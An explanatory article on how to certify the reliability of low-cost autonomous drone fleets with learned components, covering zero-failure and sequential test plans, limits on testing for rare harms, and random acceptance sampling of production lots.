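# Certifying the reliability of fleets of low-cost autonomous systems with machine-learned components

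## What does it mean to certify the reliability of a fleet?

Certifying a product's reliability means testing some examples of it and stating, for people who did not run the tests, how often the others will work. Engineers have long done this for ammunition, fuses and vehicle parts, mostly with two kinds of methods. In a *reliability demonstration*, planners decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, so that a pass shows, at a stated confidence level, that reliability meets a required value. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result.

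Buyers now want such statements about cheap autonomous vehicles. The US Defense Department plans to buy about 60,000 drones after its second "Gauntlet" competition (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Each entrant had to bring 120 drones (Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*). Some cheap vehicles rely on *learned components*, which are parts of the software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules.

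For example, a buyer might order 10,000 one-way cargo drones that steer by a learned vision model and must complete 90% of their missions. Each drone is a *unit*. The 10,000 make up a *lot*, a batch that a factory produces under nominally the same conditions and the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. The *fleet* is every unit of the design in service, usually from many lots. Every unit in the fleet runs the same *model version*, a single fixed set of trained parameters.

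Machines of roughly this kind exist. In autumn 2025 the German sensor company HENSOLDT dropped a one-third-scale version of HADIS, a disposable cargo glider, from a military transport aircraft. The full-size glider is meant to carry up to 500 kg of cargo up to 120 km, with several gliders leaving one aircraft together (HENSOLDT, *Successful test campaign*, 2026). HADIS can follow waypoints, which is easier to certify than a learned vision model.

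A *mission* for the drones in the example is a half-hour flight that ends within 100 metres of a marked point with the cargo usable. The maker of the Silent Arrow GD-2000, another disposable glider, claims that it lands within that distance, according to The War Zone's *Autonomous Resupply Gliders Made Successful Deliveries On Their First Overseas Deployment*. Any other outcome is a *failure*, including a drone that will not start. Somebody has to decide before the test how to count awkward cases, such as a landing at 130 metres or a perfect landing with a smashed crate, because the definition can change the measured success rate. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an estimate from the war in Ukraine that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, but adds that the strikes are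 still imprecise. A tester who counted only precise hits would get a lower success rate from the same flights.

### What the issuer of a certificate asserts

*Reliability* is the probability that a unit completes its mission under stated conditions. According to Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, a reliability statement is complete only if it gives a probability, an intended function, a period of time and a set of conditions. Leaving out the time can mislead. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. Over a 10-hour mission, one has a reliability of 90.5% and the other 98.8%, because the first fails at a constant rate while the second's lifetimes cluster around the average.

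For the cargo drones, the issuer would have to state, for example, that units from this lot, running this model version, complete half-hour flights in this mix of weather, light and terrain with at least 90% probability, at a 95% confidence level. The mix is the *operational profile*, the probability of each condition in real use.

The *confidence level* is a property of the test procedure. If testers repeated a procedure with 95% confidence many times, 95% of the resulting bounds would be true. This does not mean that this particular lot has a 95% chance of being good. If a buyer uses only terrible factories, most of the lots that pass will still be bad, because a few bad lots slip through and there are hardly any good ones. *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard on failure rates, defines the confidence level as the probability of disqualifying a product whose true failure rate is exactly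 the specified one. A lot whose true reliability is exactly the required 90% will therefore fail a test at 95% confidence about 95 times in 100, so the maker needs a margin above the requirement. The size of that margin depends on the number of trials.

The confidence level also leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Adams notes that an interval estimate accounts only for uncertainty in the parameters of the mathematical model. If the testers flew in sunshine and the fleet flies in rain, the calculated confidence level is still 95%, because the calculation doesn't include the change in weather.

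### Four claims about one lot

The buyer wants to know whether the factory delivered what the contract describes. Whoever plans the deliveries wants to know how many crates will arrive, and an aviation regulator cares about the people underneath. All of them might accept the sentence "the fleet is 90% reliable" and mean different things by it. At least four claims are in play:

1. *Conformance*: the share of the 10,000 units that match the design.
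2. *Mission reliability*: the probability that a random unit succeeds on a random mission from the operational profile.
3. *Launch spread*: how much the number of successes varies from one launch of 100 units to the next.
4. *Harm rate*: the number of harmful events per flight hour.

Suppose inspectors strip down a large sample and find that 99% of units match the design. Suppose also that a correctly built drone completes only 85% of its missions, because the vision model mistakes some snow-covered fields for the landing site, and that a faulty drone never completes one. Mission reliability is then 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%, so the lot misses its requirement even though only about 1% of its units are defective. Strong mission results don't show that units match the design either, since 8% of them might have an antenna bracket a millimetre out of place with no effect on any flight.

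Launch spread is easier to miss, since the average can be right. If each drone in a launch of 100 succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the number of deliveries has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. About 97% of launches deliver between 84 and 96 crates. Suppose instead that fog covers the route on one day in ten, and that each drone succeeds with probability 0.45 in fog and 0.95 otherwise. Mission reliability is still 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.90, but a typical launch delivers about 95 crates on a clear day and about 45 in fog, and the standard deviation is about 15. A hospital that needs at least 80 crates would receive too few in less than one in 1,000 launches if the drones fail independently, but in about one in ten if fog affects them all.

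If testers fly 100 drones, each on its own randomly chosen day, they cannot distinguish these cases, because they will see a 90% success rate with no pattern whether or not the fog matters. To learn about launch spread, they have to fly several drones together on each of several days.

The harm rate is hard to certify mostly because tests include too little flying. Suppose the drones injure someone once per 1,000 flight hours on average. The lot will fly about 5,000 hours in all, so the buyer should expect about five injuries. A test of 100 flights covers 50 hours, and this design would have about a 95% chance (e^(−0.05)) of completing it without injuring anyone. For much rarer events, testing isn't feasible at all. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon, point out that the US military fields systems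 containing explosives or propellants after analysis has put the probability of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, because no feasible test could demonstrate a probability that low.

Mission reliability does not measure safety. At 90% reliability, about 1,000 of the 10,000 drones will fail, but that figure does not show whether they will come down in empty fields or on a road. A low harm rate does not show that the drones are useful either, because drones that never leave the ground would also have one.

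### Where the variation comes from

Let *p*(*u*, *c*, *v*, *t*) be the probability that unit *u* completes its mission in conditions *c*, running model version *v*, at time *t*. Mission reliability is the average of *p* over the units in the lot and over the operational profile, for one version and one date. A test samples some units and some conditions, nearly always with a single version and within a few weeks. Anyone who uses the result afterwards extrapolates over all four variables.

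Units vary because their motors, solder joints and camera mounts vary. Testers can fly a reusable drone twenty times to find out whether that unit is a bad one. They can fly a one-way drone only once, so they often cannot tell whether the unit or the conditions caused a failure, and even a successful flight uses up the unit.

Conditions matter at least as much, and tests tend to cover few of them. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the ranked missions in the Pentagon's first drone competition involved stationary targets, at set distances without jamming and in an urban setting. The programme's manager, Travis Metz, told senators that the scores were "a snapshot" of performance against those missions, as quoted in Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). According to Steckler,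 limited early testing left the Switchblade, an American one-way attack drone, unprepared for electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed.

The model version differs from the other three because it does not vary within the lot. Every unit carries the same parameters. Inspectors could confirm that all 10,000 copies are identical without learning whether the model confuses snow with a landing site. If it does, every drone has the same flaw. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines sharing both design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, so a whole force could fail simultaneously. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) discusses a similar problem in software agents built on one base model.

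A new software version can also substantially change the reliability of unchanged hardware. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their experience to improve a shared control policy, and the success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 93.3–99.2% of the time on robots that had contributed no training data, which is decent evidence that the skill was in the model and transferred to new units. However, all the robots were of one type, and each policy covered a single task. A reliability result for one version therefore cannot certify the next, even when the next is probably better.

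Time affects reliability by changing the other variables. Batteries age in storage, the seasons alter what the cameras record, opponents find new ways to jam, and manufacturers issue updates. Steckler notes that the American missile-defence system THAAD, first fielded in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020.

### What a low price changes

American planners distinguish *expendable* aircraft, which fly once and are lost, from *attritable* ones, which their owners hope to get back but can accept losing. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) reports an Air Force price range of $2–20 million for attritable aircraft. Alaska Native News gives a target price of $5,000, falling to about $3,000, for the small attack drones in the Pentagon's programme.

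The 10,000 cargo drones cost $5,000 each, or $50 million in total. Flying 100 of them to destruction costs $500,000, which is 1% of the lot's price. The same test on aircraft that cost $2 million each would cost $200 million. A buyer of cheap units can therefore afford to test samples large enough to draw statistical conclusions, and can fly them the way customers will, without having to recover them.

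A less reliable system may also be better value. Compare a $5,000 drone that succeeds 90% of the time with a $3,000 drone that succeeds 70% of the time. Counting only the vehicle, a successful delivery costs about $5,560 with the $5,000 drone and $4,290 with the $3,000 one. If each failure also loses a $4,000 crate, a successful delivery costs $10,000 with either drone, including the delivered crate. With more valuable cargo, the more reliable drone costs less per delivery. The buyer therefore has to justify choosing the 90% in the example. Milonas and colleagues found that the Pentagon had set no general reduced reliability requirement for attritable aircraft.

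Cheap designs also change quickly. The Pentagon programme works in six-month cycles. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, partly because failed designs cost so little to drop. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told him. Steckler thinks this reasoning holds for cheap semi-autonomous systems with a human operator, but he is much more doubtful about fully autonomous ones. The reasoning also suits a buyer who takes drones in small batches better than one who has already paid for 10,000.

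A low price only limits the losses that fall on the owner. A glider carrying half a tonne of cargo does the same damage to a house whatever its price, and a low price doesn't reduce the harm from a drone that strikes a crewed aircraft or starts a battery fire in a warehouse. Losing most of a launch at once can be just as serious if a hospital is waiting for the crates. A low price may also increase the total harm, because people buy and fly more units. At one injury per 100,000 flight hours, the 5,000 hours flown by a single lot carry roughly a 5% chance of an injury, and twenty such lots would cause one injury on average.

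## How many trials does it take to show a given reliability?

A buyer can show with 95% confidence that the cargo drones complete at least 90% of their missions by making 29 test flights, provided that all 29 succeed. If the drones' true reliability were below 90%, they would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

### Plans that allow no failures

Suppose each flight succeeds with probability *R*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* flights all succeed is then *R*ⁿ. If *R* is 0.90, ten flights all succeed about 35% of the time, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that the drone's reliability is above 90%. The probability falls to 5.2% for 28 flights and 4.7% for 29, and it is lower still if *R* is below 0.90. If a buyer accepts a lot only after 29 straight successes, a lot with reliability below 90% therefore has less than a 5% chance of being accepted,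 as 95% confidence requires.

For any required reliability *R* and confidence level *C*, the tester needs the smallest *n* for which *R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

With *R* = 0.90 and *C* = 0.95 this is −2.996 / −0.105 = 28.4, hence 29. The formula appears in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), along with sample sizes for tests that allow one or two failures. These are the numbers at 95% confidence, with a bottom row calculated in the same way:

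| Required reliability | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The numbers in the "no failures" column are close to 3 / (1 − *R*), because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(*R*) is close to −(1 − *R*) when *R* is near 1. Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten therefore takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level increases the number of trials much less. To show 90% reliability, ASTM lists 22 trials at 90% confidence and 44 at 99%.

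Published results need some care because people use "95%" in two ways. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2%, while the formula above gives 86.1%. Both are correct. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk between a lower bound that is too high and an upper bound that is too low. A buyer who only worries about bad drones can put all of the risk on the lower bound, as the formula does.

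All of these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Drones that run the same model version or fly in the same fog can fail together, in which case 29 flights provide less evidence of reliability than 29 independent flights would.

### Allowing some failures

A zero-failure plan is unforgiving. If a bird hits one drone out of 29, the lot fails, however good the other drones are. The planner can allow up to *r* failures instead, at the price of a larger sample. The probability of seeing at most *r* failures in *n* independent flights is

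P(at most *r* failures) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *R*)ⁱ *R*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *r*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* flights fail. The planner picks the smallest *n* for which this probability is at most 1 − *C* when *R* equals the required value. The two right-hand columns of the table above come from this calculation.

The same sum also gives a lower bound on reliability after a test. If *r* of *n* flights failed, the bound is the value of *R* at which the sum equals 1 − *C*. This is the one-sided form of the bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. A spreadsheet computes it as 1 − BETA.INV(*C*, *r* + 1, *n* − *r*).

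Suppose the buyer flies 100 cargo drones and four fail. The lower bound on reliability is about 91.1%, so the lot meets its requirement. If five fail, the bound is about 89.8% and the lot misses its requirement, even though 95 of the 100 drones got through. A single failure lowers the bound more in a small test. In ASTM's example of a 22-unit test at 90% confidence, zero failures demonstrate 90% reliability, and one failure lowers that to 83.4%.

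The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly cautious. Failures come in whole numbers, so the planner usually cannot set the risk at exactly 5% and must accept a slightly lower one, such as the 4.7% of the 29-flight plan. In return, the stated confidence holds for any true reliability, even with small samples.

### How often a good drone fails the test

The *consumer's risk* is the chance that the buyer accepts a lot that falls short, and the *producer's risk* is the chance that a good enough lot is rejected. The confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. An *operating characteristic curve* shows both by plotting the probability of passing against the true reliability *R*. For a plan that allows no failures in *n* trials, the curve is *R*ⁿ.

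A drone with a true reliability of 95% fails half as often as the contract allows, but its chance of passing the 29-flight test is only 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. The buyer would therefore reject more than three-quarters of lots this reliable. The table compares this plan with two larger ones that also give 95% confidence in 90% reliability.

| True reliability | 29 flights, no failures allowed | 61 flights, 2 allowed | 179 flights, 11 allowed |
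|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% | 81% |
| 97% | 41% | 72% | 99% |
| 99% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Under the 29-flight plan, a maker needs a true reliability of 97.6% for an even chance of passing and 99.6% for a 90% chance. A small zero-failure test is therefore much stricter in practice than the contract's requirement, and the maker pays for the difference in better parts or rejected lots.

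At $5,000 per drone, the plan with 179 flights costs $895,000 and the plan with 29 flights costs $145,000. The extra $750,000 is 1.5% of the lot's $50 million price, which seems worth paying if it raises the chance of keeping a sound lot from 23% to 81%. A buyer who expects the true reliability to be around 99% has much less reason to pay it. Few buyers of expensive missiles could afford 150 extra flights.

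Allowing retests makes a test easier to pass. If a maker can submit the same lot three times and needs only one pass, a lot with exactly 90% reliability has about a 13.5% chance of passing the 29-flight test. With unlimited attempts, it will eventually pass. The confidence level of a passed test means little unless the buyer knows how many tests the maker has failed.

### Stopping early

Testers may also be tempted to extend a single test after a failure. A tester who plans 29 flights and sees one failure might extend the test to 46 flights with one failure allowed, then to 61 with two allowed if a second drone fails. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk below 5%, but a lot with exactly 90% reliability now has three chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is about 9%.

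Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect in simulated robot tests in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* When they reapplied a standard method for a fixed number of trials after each new result, the false positive rate rose above the 5% limit that the method is supposed to guarantee.

Stopping a test early is harmless when no later result could change the verdict. A zero-failure test can therefore stop at the first failure. If a drone's true reliability is 80%, the test ends after about five flights on average, so a bad design uses up few units. A test with no failures has to run for all 29 flights.

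Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a way to look at the data after every trial and stay within the error rates. The tester chooses an unacceptable reliability and a satisfactory one, say 90% and 95%. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at 95% than at 90%. A success multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a failure halves it. The test stops when the ratio leaves a range fixed in advance.

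A consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 20% give an upper limit of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and a lower limit of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The tester accepts the lot after 52 straight successes, and each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 13. The tester rejects the lot if three drones fail within the first 12 flights, or four within the first 26.

Wald's approximations put the average length of this test at about 114 flights for a drone that is 95% reliable and 65 for one that is 90% reliable. The fixed plan with nearly the same risks takes 179. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average at either of these reliabilities. The average can be longer for reliabilities between the two. It is close to 125 flights at about 94%, and an unlucky sequence can exceed 179, so in practice a buyer has to set a maximum number of flights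 and accept slightly different error rates.

The saving from stopping early also depends on whether the drones fly one at a time or in batches. If a crew launches 30 in a morning and gets all the results at once, it cannot stop after the twelfth.

Robotics researchers have revived these methods for learned control policies because each trial on a real robot takes a person's time. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories usually judge a policy on 20 to 30 runs. That is enough to show roughly 86–90% reliability if every run succeeds, and less if any run fails.

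Snyder and colleagues studied how to decide which of two policies is better, rather than whether one policy meets a fixed requirement. In their method, STEP, evaluators first choose the permitted error rate and the largest number of trials they can run. A computer then calculates whether to stop at each possible tally of successes. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for much longer than the other, succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. With STEP or the other sequential tests, 17 to 23 trials per policy would have been enough for a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *AnyRank* extends the approach to ranking several policies and reports up to 50% fewer hardware runs than other rigorous methods.

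Sequential tests help most when the difference is large. In another of Snyder's experiments, two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the tests could decide between them. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would have taken about 500 trials. *Physical AI* gives a comparable figure of 356 trials per policy to distinguish 60% from 70%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. By the same formula, a buyer needs about 435 flights of each model version to detect an increase in the cargo drones' reliability from 90% to 95%. Comparing two unknown reliabilities takes many more flights than comparing one with a fixed requirement.

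Some of those trials are needed because each result is reduced to a pass or a fail. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores, which can distinguish two policies in fewer trials. For the cargo drones, the obvious score is the distance from the marked point. However, a better average distance does not prove a higher success rate, since a drone that occasionally lands in a lake can still have a good typical score if it usually lands within five metres.

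### Counting hours instead of flights

Some failures depend on time in the air more than on the number of flights. If a unit fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, whatever its age, then it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*). A test with a total of *T* hours across all units ends without a failure with probability e^(−*λT*). Setting this equal to 1 − *C* gives

*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ*,

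which at 95% confidence is about 3/*λ* hours. For the cargo drones, 90% success over half an hour corresponds to a failure rate of 0.21 per hour, and the formula gives 14.2 hours, or 28.4 flights. It is the same result as before, in different units.

To show that a product averages 1,000 hours between failures, the tester needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. The producer's risk is as severe as in the pass/fail case. ASTM notes that a product whose true average is exactly 1,000 hours passes only 5% of the time, and that a product needs a true average of about 4,330 hours to pass half the time.

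The formula contains only the total, so three units that run for 1,000 hours each would count the same as 100 units that run for 30 hours each. This is true only if the failure rate is constant. Engineers often describe a changing rate with the *Weibull* model, in which a unit survives *t* hours with probability e^(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*). Here *η* is the age by which 63% of units have failed. The exponent *β* is 1 for a constant rate, above 1 for parts that wear out, and below 1 when some units have early defects. With *η* = 1,000 hours, the probability of a clean test is:

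| Failure pattern | 3 units for 1,000 hours each | 100 units for 30 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Early defects (*β* = 0.5) | 5% | about 3 in 100 million |
| Constant rate (*β* = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Wear-out (*β* = 2) | 5% | 91% |

If bearings wear out in this way, the test with 100 units gives almost no evidence of a 1,000-hour life, because no unit runs long enough for its bearings to fail. If some units have bad solder joints, the same test will almost certainly expose the defect, while three units could easily all be sound. ASTM calls the constant-rate assumption conservative compared with wear-out, which is true when each unit runs for at least the claimed life. When units run for less time and parts wear out, the assumption overstates reliability.

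For a drone that flies once, for half an hour, many short tests are the right choice because no unit will fly long enough to wear out. However, flight hours don't measure the effects of two years in a warehouse. They are also a poor measure of exposure for a vision model, which doesn't wear out. Its failures depend on what the camera sees, so 1,000 hours over one valley may reveal less than 30 hours over many valleys.

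### Failures too rare to test for

Because a test takes about 3/*λ* hours, the reliability anyone can show by testing is limited. Two 1993 papers argued this for the software in systems such as airliners.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so one copy would have to be tested for more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

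Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could shorten the wait by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted such a trend to data on six programs. For one, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Even these figures depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data.

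*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging gives diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total test time rose by a factor of nearly 12.

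Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate can infer from a clean record. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and a 95% chance of only another 53. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation. Strong evidence from other sources would shorten this, but they show that nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that evidence. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of surviving a million must essentially have believed the system could do so before testing it.

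IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical software. However, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The best-known calculation for machines with learned components is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on autonomous cars by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, and the developer wants to estimate their rate to within 20%, the distance rises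 to 8.8 billion miles and the time to 400 years.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles free of them would be enough to show reliability on those measures. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove a car is safe by test driving before they release it. A commercial fleet can cover 275 million miles in service, but by then people have already been exposed to the risk. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, whereas manufacturers update their cars and move them to new places as the miles accumulate.

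### Which claims about cheap units a buyer can test

Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above one per 1,000 hours "low reliability" and a rate below one per ten million hours "ultrareliability". A cargo drone that completes 90% of its half-hour missions fails about once in five hours. That failure rate is well within the range that testers can measure, but the drone's safety may not be. The table shows the smallest test that would support each of several claims about the example lot at 95% confidence. Its costs include only the price of the drones.

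| Claim | Flights without the failure or injury in question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completes at least 90% of missions | 29 | $145,000 |
| Completes at least 99% of missions | 299 | $1.5 million |
| Completes at least 99.9% of missions | 2,995 | $15 million |
| Injures someone less than once per 1,000 flight hours | about 6,000 | $30 million |
| Injures someone less than once per 100,000 flight hours | about 600,000 | $3 billion |

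Testing can easily show mission reliability of up to about 99%. Showing 99.9% uses up almost a third of the lot. Testing can't practically support the injury claims for one-way drones, because each half-hour of testing destroys a $5,000 vehicle, and the claim in the last row would take 60 lots.

A larger lot does not reduce the number of injuries that could still occur after a clean test unless the buyer tests a larger share of it. Suppose the buyer flies 1% of a lot and sees no injuries. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries per sample. The lot is 100 times as large as the sample, so the result is compatible with about 300 injuries across the lot, whether it contains 10,000 drones or a million. If the buyer tested 10% and saw no injuries, about 30 would still be possible. Tests of this kind therefore give little assurance to a buyer who would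 find even two injuries unacceptable.

Claims about whole launches are also expensive to test. For the hospital that needs at least 80 crates from a launch of 100 drones, each launch is a single trial. Showing that 90% of launches deliver enough crates takes 29 successful launches, or 2,900 drones, which cost $14.5 million.

Reusable units make it possible to test for rarer events, because the owner can fly the same aircraft again for the cost of power, repairs and staff. A delivery company with 1,000 drones could reach 300,000 hours by flying each one for 300 hours. If nobody is hurt, that is enough to support a claim of less than one injury per 100,000 hours. Supporting a claim of less than one per ten million hours would take 30,000 hours per drone, which is more than three years of continuous flight.

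For claims beyond that, a buyer needs evidence other than test flights, and learned components make such evidence harder to get. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers cannot yet prove the design of a learned system correct, which makes operational testing more important even for claims it cannot support. They suggest looking at the simpler parts of the machine. An autonomous car can have a separate safety system that does little more than stop the car, and engineers may be able to build and verify that system without machine learning. On a cargo drone, the equivalent might be a device that cuts the motors and opens a parachute when the drone leaves its corridor. Testers could trigger it on the ground thousands of times without losing a drone, but those tests would not show how often a drone falling under a parachute still hurts someone.

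## What does testing a sample show about the rest of a production lot?

If a buyer tests 59 of the 10,000 cargo drones, chosen at random, and finds no defects, the buyer can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the lot are defective. A *defective* unit does not meet its specification, for instance because a motor mount has cracked or a battery connector is loose. The result describes conformance to the specification, which the buyer can often test without flying a mission.

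Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The telephone system used so many parts that inspecting every one cost too much. Their plans have a lot size *N*, a sample size *n* and an *acceptance number* *c*, which is the largest number of defective units allowed in the sample for the lot to be accepted. Dodge and Romig looked for the cheapest plan that kept the buyer's risk of accepting a bad lot below a chosen level.

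### The calculation for a lot of fixed size

The binomial plans for flight tests treat each flight as a new trial with the same chance of success. A lot is a finite collection, and inspectors don't put a unit back after testing it, so the odds shift slightly with every draw. If *D* of the *N* units are defective, a random sample of *n* contains exactly *i* defective units with probability

P(*i*) = C(*D*, *i*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*).

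The denominator counts all possible samples and the numerator counts those with *i* defective units. This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. Adding P(*i*) from *i* = 0 to *c* gives the probability that the lot passes.

Suppose a lot of 200 drones contains 10 defective ones (5%), and the buyer accepts the lot only if every drone in the sample is sound. The first drone tested is sound with probability 190/200. If it is, the second is sound with probability 189/199, and so on. The product of these fractions is the chance that the lot passes. It is 5.2% after 50 drones and 4.9% after 51, so the buyer has to test 51 to bring that chance below 5%. In a lot of 10,000 with 500 defective drones, the buyer has to test 59.

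| Lot size | Defective units (5%) | Units to test, none defective | Share of the lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
| 200 | 10 | 51 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 | 0.006% |

The required sample stops growing as lots get larger because removing sound units has little effect on the share of defective units in a large lot. After 50 sound drones are drawn from the lot of 200, the ten defective ones are among the remaining 150. Their share has risen from 5% to 6.7%, so the next draw is more likely to find one. In the lot of 10,000, the share barely changes, and the required sample is 59, the same as the binomial formula gives.

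Many inspectors test a fixed percentage of each lot, which gives buyers of small lots poor protection. Fire Point, a Ukrainian drone maker that buys its warheads from other companies, cuts open every twentieth munition to check the batch, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. In a batch of 200, that means ten munitions. If 5% of the batch were defective, ten chosen at random would all be sound about 59% of the time. In a batch of 10,000, the same rule uses up 500 munitions, when 59 would be enough to support the 5% claim.

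### Why the sample has to be random

The hypergeometric formula treats the lot as a fixed set of sound and defective units, and the only randomness is in which units are drawn for testing. It therefore holds however the defects arose or cluster within the lot.

Suppose one bad reel of solder spoiled drones 4,001 to 4,500 in a lot of 10,000. A random sample of 59 would still have only a 4.8% chance of missing all 500 bad drones, but a sample of 59 consecutive drones from a random point in the production run would miss them about 94% of the time. Cutting open every twentieth munition spreads the sample across the lot, but it can miss faults that follow a regular pattern. If four nozzles took turns filling the munitions, every twentieth munition would come from the same nozzle, and a fault in any of the other three would never appear in the sample.

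Inferring from a random sample to the rest of the lot does not require independent trials, which is an advantage over the flight-test calculations. The same reasoning applies, in a limited form, to test flights. If the buyer flies 59 randomly chosen drones on one morning, and the weather affects them all alike, the result still supports a claim about how the whole lot would have performed at that range that morning, but not on other mornings.

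The inspector has to give every unit the same chance of selection by numbering the units, choosing numbers with a random number generator, and pulling those drones from whichever pallets hold them. Ideally, the seller doesn't know the chosen numbers beforehand. A seller who chooses the sample can pass with a lot that is half defective, as long as there are 59 good drones to submit. Entrants in the Pentagon's Gauntlet competition brought their own drones, so their scores are evidence of what the makers can build and much weaker evidence of what they will ship.

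Test results from prototypes are even harder to apply to a production lot. Engineers who build 59 drones by hand notice a misaligned camera and fix it, and they may use parts that the factory later replaces with cheaper ones. No statistical formula can extend the prototypes' results to the production lot, because no production unit had any chance of being in the sample. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, described a company that won a tender worth about $395,000 for 1,000 drones and then fitted low-quality cameras and video transmitters. A random sample from the delivered drones could have exposed the substitution if the inspectors had checked those parts, but tests of an earlier model could not have.

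The sampling calculation still holds when a lot mixes suppliers, but the result is less useful. Suppose 8,000 of the cargo drones have cameras from a supplier with 1% defective and 2,000 have cameras from a supplier with 15% defective. The whole lot is 3.8% defective and meets a 5% limit. But a depot that receives only drones with the second kind of camera gets a 15% defect rate, and the next lot may contain more of them. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-51227C* therefore defines a lot as items from one manufacturer and one plant, made from the same materials, under the same conditions and at the same time. The buyer of the drones could treat each camera supplier's units as a separate lot, but would then have to test a second sample.

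Some defects appear only after delivery. A drone with a poor battery seal may pass every test on the day it arrives and fail after a damp winter in a warehouse. The sample results are correct for the lot on the test date but may not hold after storage. A buyer who stores drones needs to test a second random sample from the warehouse, or use tests that simulate ageing and are supported by some evidence.

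The test can also miss defects. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the defective drones they examine, a lot in which 5% of the drones are defective passes the 59-unit plan 9% of the time instead of 4.8%. Restoring the original protection requires a sample of 74.

### Plans for a series of lots

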